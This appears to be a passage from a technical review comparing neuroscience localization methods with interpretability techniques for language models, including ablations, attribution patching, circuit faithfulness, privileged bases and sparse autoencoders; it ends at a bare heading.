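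The loss also varied widely between models. Zeroing 1% of units caused a loss of 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, and an average of about 4 points in the other five. In DeepSeek the loss was 0.76 points, less than the average loss from zeroing random units. How consistently the same units were selected for a phenomenon did not significantly predict the loss from silencing them (correlation 0.16), so reliable selectivity is a poor guide to causal importance.

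The last row of the table is a weak answer to the worry about zeroing. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe calculating one average over all units in all layers and giving every silenced unit that value, rather than the unit's own mean. In five of the seven models, this average was smaller than 0.001, so the method was almost the same as zeroing, and the losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. An outlier unit with a normal value of 50 would still drop to about zero. A proper test would use each unit's own mean, as Sun and colleagues did.

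The two methods' results differed more in the other two models, GPT-2 XL and Gemma. These models probably account for most of the extra damage from random units in that row.

The same study found that the units selected for agreement partly overlap between languages. In Gemma, agreement masks for Russian and English shared about 10% of their units on average, and those for Chinese and English about 2%. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar tended to share more of their units for subject-verb agreement (rank correlation 0.46). This fits a shared mechanism for agreement, but Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that they would need further causal tests to show that the shared units matter. In the reported ablations, they tested each mask only on its own phenomenon. Running all 67 masks on all 67 phenomena would show whether silencing the units for one kind of agreement also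 harms other kinds, and whether it spares the rest of grammar.

### Damage that spares other abilities

Neuropsychologists call it a single dissociation when damage to one area impairs one ability but not another. This suggests that the area specifically supports the impaired ability, but that ability may just be more fragile. In a double dissociation, damage to a second area has the opposite effect, so fragility can't explain both results. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the classic example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension.

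In a language model, let L(A, 1) be the loss on task 1 after a researcher silences mask A. A double dissociation requires both

L(A, 1) > L(A, 2) and L(B, 2) > L(B, 1)

Each of the two differences must be positive, because their sum can be positive even when both lesions do more harm to the same language. Wu and colleagues found such a case when they studied language neurons in Llama-3.1-70B. Silencing the Chinese neurons raised prediction error by 8.8 more on Chinese than on English, but silencing the English neurons also raised it more on Chinese, by 4.2. The sum is still positive, at 4.6 (8.8 − 4.2), but Chinese may just be the more fragile language in that model. In Qwen3-32B, each lesion did more harm to its own language, with differences of 2.8 for Chinese and 3.7 for English.

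Even a full double dissociation doesn't prove that a system has separate modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a substantial literature showing that networks that spread each function over many shared parts can also produce double dissociations. Picking out unusual cases can also exaggerate the separation. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* discusses 30 patients with damage to the left arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of nerve fibers. Their scores for naming pictures and repeating words correlated at 0.73, but one patient named 95% of the pictures and repeated 60% of the words, while another named 28% of the pictures and repeated all the words.

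Jamaa and colleagues looked for this kind of specificity in 11 language models and 5 vision-language models. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters. Using the ten-story false-belief localizer and the arithmetic localizer, they zeroed the top 1% of units, the bottom 1%, and 15 random sets of the same size. They then gave the models three tests of false belief and three of mathematics, two of which included images.

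Silencing the top units did not do significantly more damage than silencing the control units on these tests. On the text-only mathematics test, silencing the bottom units did significantly more damage than silencing either the top or the random ones. On all three false-belief tests, silencing the arithmetic units did more damage than silencing the theory of mind units.

The damage from silencing the bottom units is less surprising given that these units have the most negative t, meaning that in the arithmetic localizer they respond more to easy sums than to hard ones. Outliers may also have contributed. Because the researchers averaged over tokens, a coordinate with a massive positive value would have a higher average on the shorter, easier prompts and so fall into the bottom set, while one with a massive negative value would fall into the top set. This is speculation, but checking the size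 of the selected units' activations would settle it.

The comparison between localizers is stronger evidence against a special role for the theory of mind units in reasoning about beliefs. If they had such a role, silencing them should do more harm on false-belief tests than silencing the arithmetic units. The most likely alternative explanation is that there were only ten stories per condition, so many of the selected units may be unrelated to beliefs.

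The scoring may also have made the results less clear. The models had to answer by generating the letter of the correct option, so any damage to their ability to follow that format would count as a loss of mathematical ability or theory of mind. Jamaa and colleagues took their results as a reason to doubt contrast localizers and to look for broader sets of stimuli. The results are strong evidence against using the ten-story localizer to choose 1% of a model's units, but weaker evidence against contrasts with more and better-matched stimuli.

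### The Donkey Kong transistor

Even with better stimuli and gentler ablations, lesion results would still be hard to interpret. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this problem on a chip that engineers understand completely, the processor of an early Atari games console. They simulated the chip running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They forced each of its 3,510 transistors permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game could still draw its first frame.

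Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Damaging any one of another 200 stopped two games, and any one of a further 186 stopped only one. A researcher who knew nothing about the chip might call some of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors" and others "Space Invaders transistors", and could even cite a double dissociation between the games.

The chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and no part of the chip is dedicated to Donkey Kong. One game may need a particular operation during startup when the others don't. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" and think it unlikely to generalize to other games. The lesion shows that the game needs the transistor, but not what the transistor does.

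The simulated chip is as easy to record, rerun and damage as a transformer, but the lesion test still gave a misleading result. The lesion also did more than remove a transistor, because a transistor stuck on sends false signals to the rest of the chip, much as a zeroed unit can in a transformer.

Like the games, tests of grammar, mathematics and theory of mind each require many basic operations. If silencing some units harms only the false-belief test, those units might represent beliefs or just keep track of objects. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the chip could repeat a single operation at every step. The equivalent for a language model would be many small tests that each depend mainly on one operation, such as recalling which box holds the apple.

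## Selecting units by their effect on the output

A localizer ranks units by how they respond, and researchers find out only afterwards whether those units affect the output. Researchers can also rank units directly by their effect on the output, and the two rankings can be very different.

Suppose a model must continue "The keys on the table" with "are" rather than "is". One neuron has an activation of 3 after "keys" and 0 after "key", but later layers don't use it to choose the verb, so it doesn't affect the answer. Another neuron has an activation of 0.6 after a plural subject and 0.2 after a singular one, and later layers rely on it to choose the verb. This second neuron averages 0.4 over a balanced set of sentences. If it also averages 0.4 for nonwords, the language localizer will miss it, even though it changes the answer.

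### Attribution patching

The direct way to measure a neuron's effect is activation patching, which gives that neuron its value from a matched alternative text, here "The key on the table". Let m be the model's preference for the right answer, here its score for "are" minus its score for "is". If z is the neuron's activation on the original text and z′ its activation on the alternative, then

effect = m(z) − m(z′)

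Measuring each neuron's effect on the output separately takes one extra run per neuron. For the feed-forward neurons in Qwen2.5-72B, that is about 2.4 million runs for each pair of texts.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, derive it by treating m as a straight line near the original activation:

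m(z′) ≈ m(z) + (z′ − z) × ∂m/∂z

Rearranging gives

effect ≈ (z − z′) × ∂m/∂z

The gradient ∂m/∂z is the rate at which m changes when the neuron's activation z changes slightly. Two ordinary forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every neuron.

The neuron that only detects "keys" has a gradient of zero, so its score is (3 − 0) × 0 = 0. If the neuron that helps choose the verb has a gradient of 5, its score is (0.6 − 0.2) × 5 = 2. A neuron with the same activation on both texts scores zero whatever its gradient. Attribution patching therefore misses parts the model needs for every text, such as the nearly constant massive activations in Llama 2.

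### Where the straight line fails

The estimate is accurate only to the extent that m keeps changing at its initial rate. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two common situations in which the estimate misses important components.

Gradients can underestimate the effect of changing an attention score when the attention weight is close to 0 or 1. If only one earlier token's score changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. For example, lowering the score from 6 to −2 reduces the weight from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88, but the gradient at 6 predicts a drop of only 0.02 because the curve is nearly flat there.

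The other source of error is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the true total is 0.1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives −0.99, which reduces the estimated total to 0.01.

Kramár and colleagues reduce the first problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly, and the second by repeating the estimate with the gradient blocked at a different layer each time. They also recommend checking the highest-scoring components with real activation patching.

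Attribution patching can also overestimate effects. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that attribution scores were on average about twice as large as the measured effects and explained only 27% of their variation. Zhang and Wang tested 14 combinations of model and task in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching.

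Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to nonlinearity in later layers and correct for it with a second-order term. The correction helped much less for feed-forward neurons measured after their nonlinear function, which they attribute to the model's nearly linear response to those neurons. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) measured the effects of 256 such neurons per layer exactly and used the errors they found to correct the other estimates. The remaining error was about 1% of the total effect in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Attribution patching is therefore probably more reliable for ranking feed-forward neurons than for ranking attention heads, though a researcher should still test the selected neurons directly.

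### Circuits and faithfulness

Silencing parts of a model shows whether a task depends on them, but not whether they are enough to do it. To test that, researchers look for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that reproduces its behavior on the task when the rest carries misleading values.

They treat the model as a network whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward layers. An edge connects each node to every later node that receives its output. Because each node's input is a sum of earlier outputs, a researcher can change what travels along one edge and leave the others alone. To test a circuit, they run the model on the original text but give every edge outside the circuit its value from the alternative text. The circuit's faithfulness is

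F = (m_circuit − m_alternative) / (m_full − m_alternative)

where m_full is the intact model's preference for the right answer on the original text and m_alternative is its preference for that same answer on the alternative text. If these are 4 and −4, and the circuit alone gives 2.8, its faithfulness is 6.8 / 8 = 0.85. A score above 1 is possible if the circuit leaves out edges that work against the right answer.

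### Ten tasks and their circuits

Hanna and colleagues used circuits to ask whether language models separate language from thought. They adopted Mahowald and colleagues' distinction between formal competence (getting the form of language right) and functional competence (using language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation).

The five formal tasks were matching a verb to its subject, matching a pronoun to a gendered noun, choosing between "never" and "ever", naming a category ("Roses are a type of flower"), and inflecting invented words (one "trult", two "trults"). The five functional tasks were identifying who received an object, remembering which box holds what, recalling an object's color, choosing a year later than a given one, and naming a country's capital.

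The study covered five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers scored every edge with a more accurate version of attribution patching, which averages the gradient at several points between the two texts. They kept just enough of the highest-scoring edges to reach 85% faithfulness. The resulting circuits contained from 0.71% of the model's edges for verb agreement to 3.00% for object colors.

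The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. The median overlap was 0.15 between circuits for formal tasks, 0.11 between circuits for functional tasks, and 0.11 between the two groups. Nearly all of the overlaps were well above chance, but they don't suggest a single language network. If one existed, the circuits for formal tasks should have overlapped far more with each other than with those for functional tasks.

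It is hard to say how low an overlap of 0.15 is. Circuits of different sizes can't overlap completely, so the verb agreement and object color circuits could reach 0.24 at most. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that even for one task, resampling the data, rewording the prompts or changing the settings produced very different circuits. The best comparison would be the overlap between two circuits for the same task, found from separate data. The closest comparison here is between the circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, which had an overlap of 0.43.

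Hanna and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks, which separated the groups more clearly. Median faithfulness was 0.11 when a formal circuit ran another formal task and 0.14 when a functional circuit ran another functional task. When a circuit ran a task from the other group, the median was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Clustering the tasks by these scores put all the formal tasks, and no functional ones, in one cluster. The groups separated even more clearly when they built circuits from whole nodes or from individual coordinates of each node's output.

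They argue that running one task's circuit on another task is a reasonable measure of similarity because it gives more weight to the edges that matter most, while overlap counts every edge equally. That seems right, but the scores are low. A typical formal circuit recovers 85% of the model's performance on its own task and only 11% on another formal task, so formal circuits share some important parts but are far from interchangeable.

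### Four domains in 46 tasks

Han and colleagues found a much sharper division. They divided the functional side into three kinds of reasoning. Neuroscientists associate mathematics, logic and code with the human brain's multiple demand network, social reasoning with the theory of mind network, and physical reasoning with a network that responds when people predict how objects will behave. With language, this made four domains, covering 46 tasks.

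Each task consists of pairs of problems with different answers. In one task, Ali has just won or lost a competition, and the model has to say how Ali feels. In another, someone drops a rubber duck or an iron chain into water, and the model has to say whether it floats or sinks. The researchers used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and, for each model, kept only the pairs in which it answered both problems correctly. For each task, they used attribution patching to select the 0.1% of feed-forward neurons that most supported the right answer, or between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per model.

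They then checked the selection with real interventions. They took the neurons selected for one task, ran the model on a different task, and replaced those neurons' values with their values from the alternative version of that problem. The table shows the average overlap between tasks and the average loss of accuracy.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss within domain (points) | Loss in other domains (points) |
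|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Mathematics, logic and code | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All | 46 | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

All six models showed the same pattern. When the researchers sorted the tasks into four clusters using only the overlaps, the result closely matched the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance.

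The domains use mostly different neurons but share some. If two tasks have 2,000 neurons each, an overlap of 12.9% means they share about 460, and 3.0% means about 120. Two random sets of 2,000 from 2 million neurons would share about two.

The overall averages also depend heavily on mathematics, logic and code, which supply about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally would lower the average loss within domains from 25.9 points to 19.1. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in accuracy loss wasn't statistically significant.

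The size of the loss also depends on what replaces the neurons' values. Values from the alternative problem push the model toward the wrong answer. In one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also replaced the neurons' values with their averages, which don't point to a particular wrong answer. This reduced the loss within mathematics, logic and code from 32.9 points to 8.0, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. The losses in other domains were smaller still, so the separation between domains remained. But the large losses mostly show how strongly these neurons can steer an answer, and are weaker evidence of how much of an ability disappears without them.

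### Could the prompts explain the domains?

Tasks in one domain share vocabulary as well as a kind of reasoning, so Han and colleagues ran two controls. The first repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which does well on the language tasks but usually gives the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem. Its overlaps separated language from the rest but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning, so the prompts alone are not enough to produce the four domains. However, GPT-2 small is hundreds of times smaller than the other models and can barely tell the paired problems apart, so it may be too weak to test whether a capable model groups problems by topic.

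They also clustered the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. The best of four similarity measures, based on a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, gave an index of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for neuron overlap. Being in the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they controlled for prompt similarity, but the effect was much weaker with the sentence measure (0.14) than with the other three (0.38 to 0.47).

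These controls make a purely semantic explanation unlikely, but they may not fully account for prompt format. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that sentence templates for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them, even though the task was the same. In the 46-task study, seven of the nine physical tasks share one layout, with two solved examples followed by the problem, which could explain some of their overlap.

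The type of answer could also matter, because the researchers scored neurons at the last token before the answer. A neuron that helps the model write numbers would be useful for most of the arithmetic and some of the code. The study includes arithmetic in words and code problems with non-numerical answers, so comparing tasks by answer type would be a simple way to check this.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

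The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Both find that the parts selected for one language task contribute more to other language tasks than to reasoning, and both find similar amounts of overlap among language tasks. They differ in how much overlap they find between language tasks and non-language tasks.

| | Ten-task circuit study | 46-task neuron study |
|---|---|---|
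| Models | Five, 2 to 8 billion parameters | Six, 24 to 123 billion parameters |
| Parts compared | Edges between heads and layers | Feed-forward neurons |
| Amount selected | Enough for 85% faithfulness | Top 0.1% |
| Overlap among language tasks | 0.15 (median) | 0.10 (mean) |
| Overlap of language with other tasks | 0.11 (median) | 0.01 (mean) |

Edges are a coarse unit because an edge from a feed-forward layer carries the combined output of thousands of neurons. Two tasks can therefore share an edge but use different neurons. Hanna and colleagues found that every feed-forward layer was in every circuit. This can't be the whole explanation, because removing the edges that all the circuits shared lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

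The share of the model selected probably matters more. An 85% faithful circuit has to include many parts that each contribute a little, and these seem to be less specialized. When Han and colleagues widened their selection from 0.1% to 5% of neurons, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them, much closer to the circuit result. The circuits built from individual coordinates also covered far more than 0.1% of the model, which may be why they showed little overlap structure.

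The grouping of tasks also contributes. The circuit study's functional group combines arithmetic-like reasoning, geography and keeping track of objects, so overlap within it should be low if models separate different kinds of reasoning. In the 46-task study, three of the eight language tasks test agreement between a noun and a word like "this" or "those", and eight of the 20 mathematics tasks are variants of addition or multiplication. Such similar tasks raise the average overlap within a domain.

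Model size could contribute to the difference, but the ratio of within-domain to between-domain overlap didn't rise steadily from 24 to 123 billion parameters. Running the neuron analysis on the five smaller models would show how much of the difference is due to size.

### What activity contrasts had missed

Attribution patching found separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning, which the arithmetic and false-belief localizers had mostly failed to do. One likely reason is that attribution patching compares two problems of the same kind. A neuron that represents joy in one story and sadness in another may have the same average activity in social stories as in control stories, so a localizer would miss it. Using the gradient also excludes neurons that respond only to surface features that don't affect the answer.

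But Han and colleagues also used larger models that could solve the problems, a smaller selection, replacement values taken from real problems instead of zeros, and, for most tasks, hundreds or thousands of pairs instead of ten stories. Ranking the same neurons by their activity on the same prompts would show how much the gradient contributes.

The result also doesn't support the theory of mind localizer. Only one of the nine social tasks is about what someone believes, and it doesn't require the model to track a false belief. Most of the others are about emotions, social roles or norms. The neurons selected for "won" versus "lost" might represent good and bad outcomes without any reasoning about minds.

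### Choosing tasks by brain network

Han and colleagues present their result as evidence that brains and language models arrived at the same organization independently. However, they chose the tasks to represent four human brain networks, so the choice of tasks was not independent of those networks. They acknowledge that nobody has tested many of the tasks in a scanner, and they assigned those tasks to networks based on each network's general description.

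The choice of tasks limits which groupings the study could find. Nearly all the tasks belong clearly to one of four domains, so the study can't show whether tasks that combine domains, such as a word problem about falling objects or a story in which someone miscounts, would fall between the groups. The researchers also set the clustering method to produce four groups, so the number four is not a finding. The result still isn't circular, because the models could have used the same neurons for every task or a different set for each.

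Someone who knew nothing about the brain might also have sorted the tasks into grammar, mathematics and code, objects, and people, so the match with brain networks is most informative where it differs from this obvious grouping. Code is a partial example because, although it has a syntax and people call it a language, both human brains and these models seem to process it more like mathematics.

The false-belief and false-photograph stories would be a harder test, because they are very similar but only the belief stories strongly engage the human theory of mind network. If attribution patching grouped the belief stories with other social tasks and the photograph stories elsewhere, with the wording and answers matched, that would be much stronger evidence that models divide up reasoning as people do.

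## Coordinates and space: what stands in for cortical position

Researchers who use lesions, circuits or contrasts all treat a unit as a natural part to pick out and test. In a brain scan, a voxel at least has a physical location, and neighboring voxels tend to have similar activity. Several standard fMRI analyses depend on this spatial structure.

### What fMRI gets from physical space

Smoothing replaces each voxel's signal with a weighted average of the voxels around it, usually within a few millimeters. If ten neighboring voxels each distinguish two conditions with an effect size (d) of 0.5, and their noise is independent, averaging them keeps the difference and divides the noise by √10, which raises d to 1.58. Smoothing also makes up for small errors in aligning each brain to a shared template.

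A searchlight is a small sphere that researchers move through the brain. At each position, they train a classifier on the voxels inside the sphere and test whether it can tell the conditions apart. The resulting map can show where a local pattern distinguishes the conditions, even if no single voxel does.

Cluster-based correction uses neighboring voxels to correct for the number of tests. Researchers keep the voxels that pass a lenient threshold, then test whether any group of touching voxels is larger than expected by chance. As *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains, two neighbors are less likely to both pass by chance than one voxel alone. The difference depends on how similar their noise is, so the method needs a model of how noise is correlated across the brain.

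For years, fMRI software assumed that the correlation between voxels falls off with distance along a bell-shaped curve, but real correlations extend further. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, took scans of people at rest and ran 3 million group analyses as if there had been a task, so any significant result was a false positive. A correct method would have found a significant cluster in 5% of the analyses. The error rate was 50% or more when the initial threshold was p < 0.01, and much lower at p < 0.001, though still almost always above 5%. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) added in a commentary that the results also depend heavily on the voxel size to which researchers resample the images during alignment.

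News reports said the problem affected 40,000 papers, but that figure was an estimate of the whole fMRI literature. In *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog, Nichols estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the lenient threshold and another 13,000 or so had not corrected for multiple tests.

### A unit's number is not a position

Renumbering the feed-forward neurons in a layer of an ordinary transformer, and moving their weights to match, doesn't change the output. Smoothing activations across consecutively numbered neurons would therefore average unrelated neurons. If five of ten neurons rise for the target condition and five fall by the same amount, their average doesn't change.

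Attention heads and layers are natural groups of units in a transformer, so a researcher can run a kind of searchlight over them, training a classifier on one head or layer at a time. However, a layer of 4,096 units would be very large for a searchlight sphere.

Eklund and colleagues found in 2016 that permutation tests, which estimate chance by reshuffling the data, had close to the correct error rate. The method carries over well to transformers. A researcher can shuffle the labels of the texts, recompute t for every unit and record the largest absolute value, then repeat this a thousand times. The threshold is the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed. Shuffling labels leaves the correlations between units intact, so the test needs no assumption about neighbors.

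Aligning two models is harder because they have no shared template. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) matches units by their responses instead. Both networks get the same stimuli, each unit's responses are treated as a point, and units are paired to minimize the total squared distance between partners. If one network is larger, a unit can be split between several partners. In deep layers of both artificial and biological networks, the units matched better than chance, so what individual units respond to doesn't seem entirely arbitrary.

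### Rotating two units

Renumbering units leaves each unit's responses as they were. A rotation mixes them, and this is a more serious problem for contrasts.

Take two units, x₁ and x₂. Each averages 1 for sentences and 0 for nonwords, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Each therefore separates the conditions by 1 standard deviation. Now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees:

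u = (x₁ + x₂) / √2

v = (x₁ − x₂) / √2

The average of u is 2/√2, or 1.41, for sentences and 0 for nonwords. The average of v is 0 for both. The noise in u and v still has a standard deviation of 1, so the conditions differ by 1.41 standard deviations in u and not at all in v.

The rotation doesn't change the distances between patterns. Before it, the patterns (3, 1) and (1, 0) differ by 2 on the first unit and 1 on the second, so the squared distance is 4 + 1 = 5. Afterward, they differ by 2.12 and 0.71, and the squared distance is 4.5 + 0.5 = 5. If the next layer only multiplies these values by weights, rotating the weights to match also keeps the layer's output the same.

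A contrast map of the first version shows two moderately selective units. A map of the second shows one strongly selective unit and one unselective unit, although both versions carry the same information and perform the same computation. Lesion results also differ, because silencing x₁ leaves x₂ to separate the conditions, while silencing u removes the whole difference.

With thousands of units, a rotation can completely hide an effect from tests of individual units. Suppose one direction in a 4,096-dimensional vector separates two conditions by 4 standard deviations, enough to tell them apart almost perfectly. If that direction is spread evenly over all the coordinates and the noise is equal, each unit separates the conditions by only 4/64, or 0.0625, standard deviations. With 240 stimuli per condition, each unit's expected t is 0.68.

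RSA avoids this problem because it uses only distances. For the same reason, it can't tell whether a model has a dedicated unit for each function or spreads every function over all its units. Khosla and Williams call the two sides of the disagreement "tuning matters" and "geometry is all you need". A claim about specialized units is justified only if there is reason to think that the model's coordinates are special.

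### Which coordinates are special?

Researchers call a set of coordinates privileged if something in the model or its training makes those axes different from rotated ones. Feed-forward neurons form privileged coordinates because the model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. For example, the function ReLU sets negative values to zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) counterclockwise by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The result therefore depends on the axes along which ReLU is applied.

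In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, once using feed-forward neurons and once using the coordinates of the feed-forward layers' outputs, after the model has compressed them back to the length of the residual stream. The neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller, which the researchers suspect is because the neuron axes are privileged. With a better attribution method, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behavior almost perfectly on held-out sentences.

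There is similar evidence outside language. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that axes were consistent between individual brains, between networks with different designs, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. The artificial networks were convolutional and trained on natural sensory stimuli, so the result may not extend to language transformers.

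The residual stream should have no privileged axes, since every component reads from it and writes to it through a matrix that could absorb a rotation. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, confirmed that rotating all the relevant matrices in a trained model had almost no effect on its predictions. Yet the activations still favored some coordinates. If features pointed in random directions, the values in a token's vector should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis (a measure of extreme values) of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had outlier values. After a random rotation, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3.

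Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the privileged axes to Adam, the standard method for updating a model's weights during training, because it scales the update for each weight separately. Later work supports this. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that the privileged axes did not appear in a 12-million-parameter model trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) applied Adam in rotated coordinates, and the outliers almost disappeared. *S2D* (2026) concludes from this line of work that the outliers' extreme sizes are mostly artifacts of training.

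Adam can't fully explain the outliers, though. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) presents evidence that models use them to rescale other activations. When models had another way to rescale, activations stayed much smaller even with Adam. The findings are compatible if the need for rescaling makes some activations large and Adam aligns them with individual coordinates.

The localizer studies of language and theory of mind scored units in the residual stream, whose axes are only partly privileged, for reasons that may have nothing to do with language or beliefs. Han and colleagues used feed-forward neurons and found much clearer divisions. The choice of units could explain some of that difference.

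Comparing selected units with random ones doesn't show that the original coordinates are special. Even in arbitrary coordinates, some units would carry more of the difference between conditions than others by chance. The top 1% would carry about 8% of the difference vector's squared length, compared with 1% for a random set, so silencing them would probably do more damage. A better control would be to rotate the residual stream at random, adjust the weights so that the model's output stays the same, and repeat the localizer and the ablation. If the selected units in the rotated model were just as selective and important, there would be no more reason to call the original units the model's language units than the rotated ones.

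### More features than units

Privileged axes would make it possible for each unit to have one function, but superposition gives models a reason to do something else. A vector with two coordinates can hold only two features at right angles, but it can hold three if they interfere a little:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can read out feature A by measuring how far the vector points in A's direction. The result is 1 when A is present and −0.5 when only B or C is, so setting negative values to zero recovers A perfectly as long as the features occur one at a time. However, the first unit changes for all three features and the second for two of them. No rotation can give each feature its own unit, because there are three features and only two units.

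Neurons in language models often respond to unrelated things. One neuron in a small model was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A localizer that compared Korean with English news articles could make it look like a Korean neuron, and testing it on held-out articles of the same kind would seem to confirm this. Testing it on much more varied text would reveal the mistake.

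How much this mixing matters seems to depend on the task. Arora and colleagues found 200 neurons for verb agreement, which suggests that some behaviors depend on few enough neurons to study directly. It may also be possible to train models with less mixing. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero, and many of the neurons and residual-stream coordinates in the resulting circuits matched recognizable concepts. But at a fixed model size, making the weights sparser made the model less capable.

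### Looking for a direction

One response is to keep the contrast but stop scoring units separately. The simplest method subtracts the average activation vector for the control condition from the average for the target:

w = mean_T − mean_C

Each new text then gets a single score, w · h, where h is its activation vector. In the two-unit example, w is (1, 1), and the score separates the conditions by 1.41 standard deviations no matter how the coordinates are rotated. Dividing each unit's activation by its standard deviation first can stop outlier units from dominating w, but it makes the result depend on the choice of coordinates again.

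Zou and colleagues popularized this approach in *Representation Engineering* (2023). They called their version linear artificial tomography, in a deliberate parallel with brain scanning. To study honesty, they gave a model pairs of prompts, one telling it to be honest and the other to be dishonest. They recorded the model's activations and found the main direction along which the activations differed within pairs. They used this direction to monitor the model and to change its behavior.

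Directions are even easier to overfit than single units, so held-out texts matter even more for them. If 4,096 units contain only independent noise and a researcher calculates w from 240 texts per condition, small chance differences add up across the units. As a result, w separates those same texts by about 5.8 standard deviations, although the expected separation on new texts is zero.

There is also an equivalent of a lesion. If ŵ is w rescaled to length 1, then

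h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

removes everything the vector conveys along that direction and leaves the rest alone. Unlike silencing a mask, this affects almost every unit slightly, so it can't answer whether a function is confined to a few parts of the model. It can answer whether later layers use the difference that the contrast found.

### Changing the units

The other response is to replace the units with learned features. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x and calculates a much longer list of feature activations f, from which it tries to rebuild x:

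f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the entries in f. The penalty keeps most of them at zero. Each feature has its own direction in the original activation space, and there can be more features than units, so the method can separate superposed features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) showed that, in a one-layer transformer, such features were easier to interpret than neurons.

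Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, compared GPT-2 XL with fMRI using sparse autoencoder features instead of units. They turned each of the model's 1,600-number vectors into 16,384 features, with about 50 active at a time, and had GPT-4 sort the features into types. On their own, the features for meaning predicted brain responses in eight people listening to stories. The correlation was 0.285, which was 94% of the best performance.

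They then divided the semantic features into five groups, such as emotion and location, and used earlier brain studies to predict which of five language regions each group would match best. The predicted and observed patterns had a rank correlation of 0.72, which is good evidence that broad types of feature differ in which regions they predict. It is weaker evidence about individual features, because human annotators relabeled 11% of the features GPT-4 had called semantic. The regions also came from a group map rather than a localizer in each person.

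Autoencoder features can't simply be treated as the model's true units, since autoencoders leave part of the activations unexplained, as Arora and colleagues point out. A larger autoencoder may also split one feature into several, and a general feature can fail to respond to inputs that a more specific one covers. The number of "language-selective" features would therefore depend partly on the size of the autoencoder. With their better attribution method, Arora and colleagues found that circuits of feed-forward neurons were about as small as circuits of autoencoder features, and the neurons required no extra training. Autoencoders seem more useful for the residual stream, which has no such neurons.

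Researchers have compared the two responses directly by testing how well each can steer a model's writing. *AxBench* (2025) had a language model rate the text from 0 to 2 on criteria including how clearly a concept appears, and found that simple baselines did better than autoencoder features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) used the same ratings on Gemma-2-9b-it, with concepts from Stack Exchange forums, but reports that autoencoder features can do better. Neither result settles which units to use for a localizer, because a direction can steer well without being one of the parts the model uses.

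### Models with a built-in map

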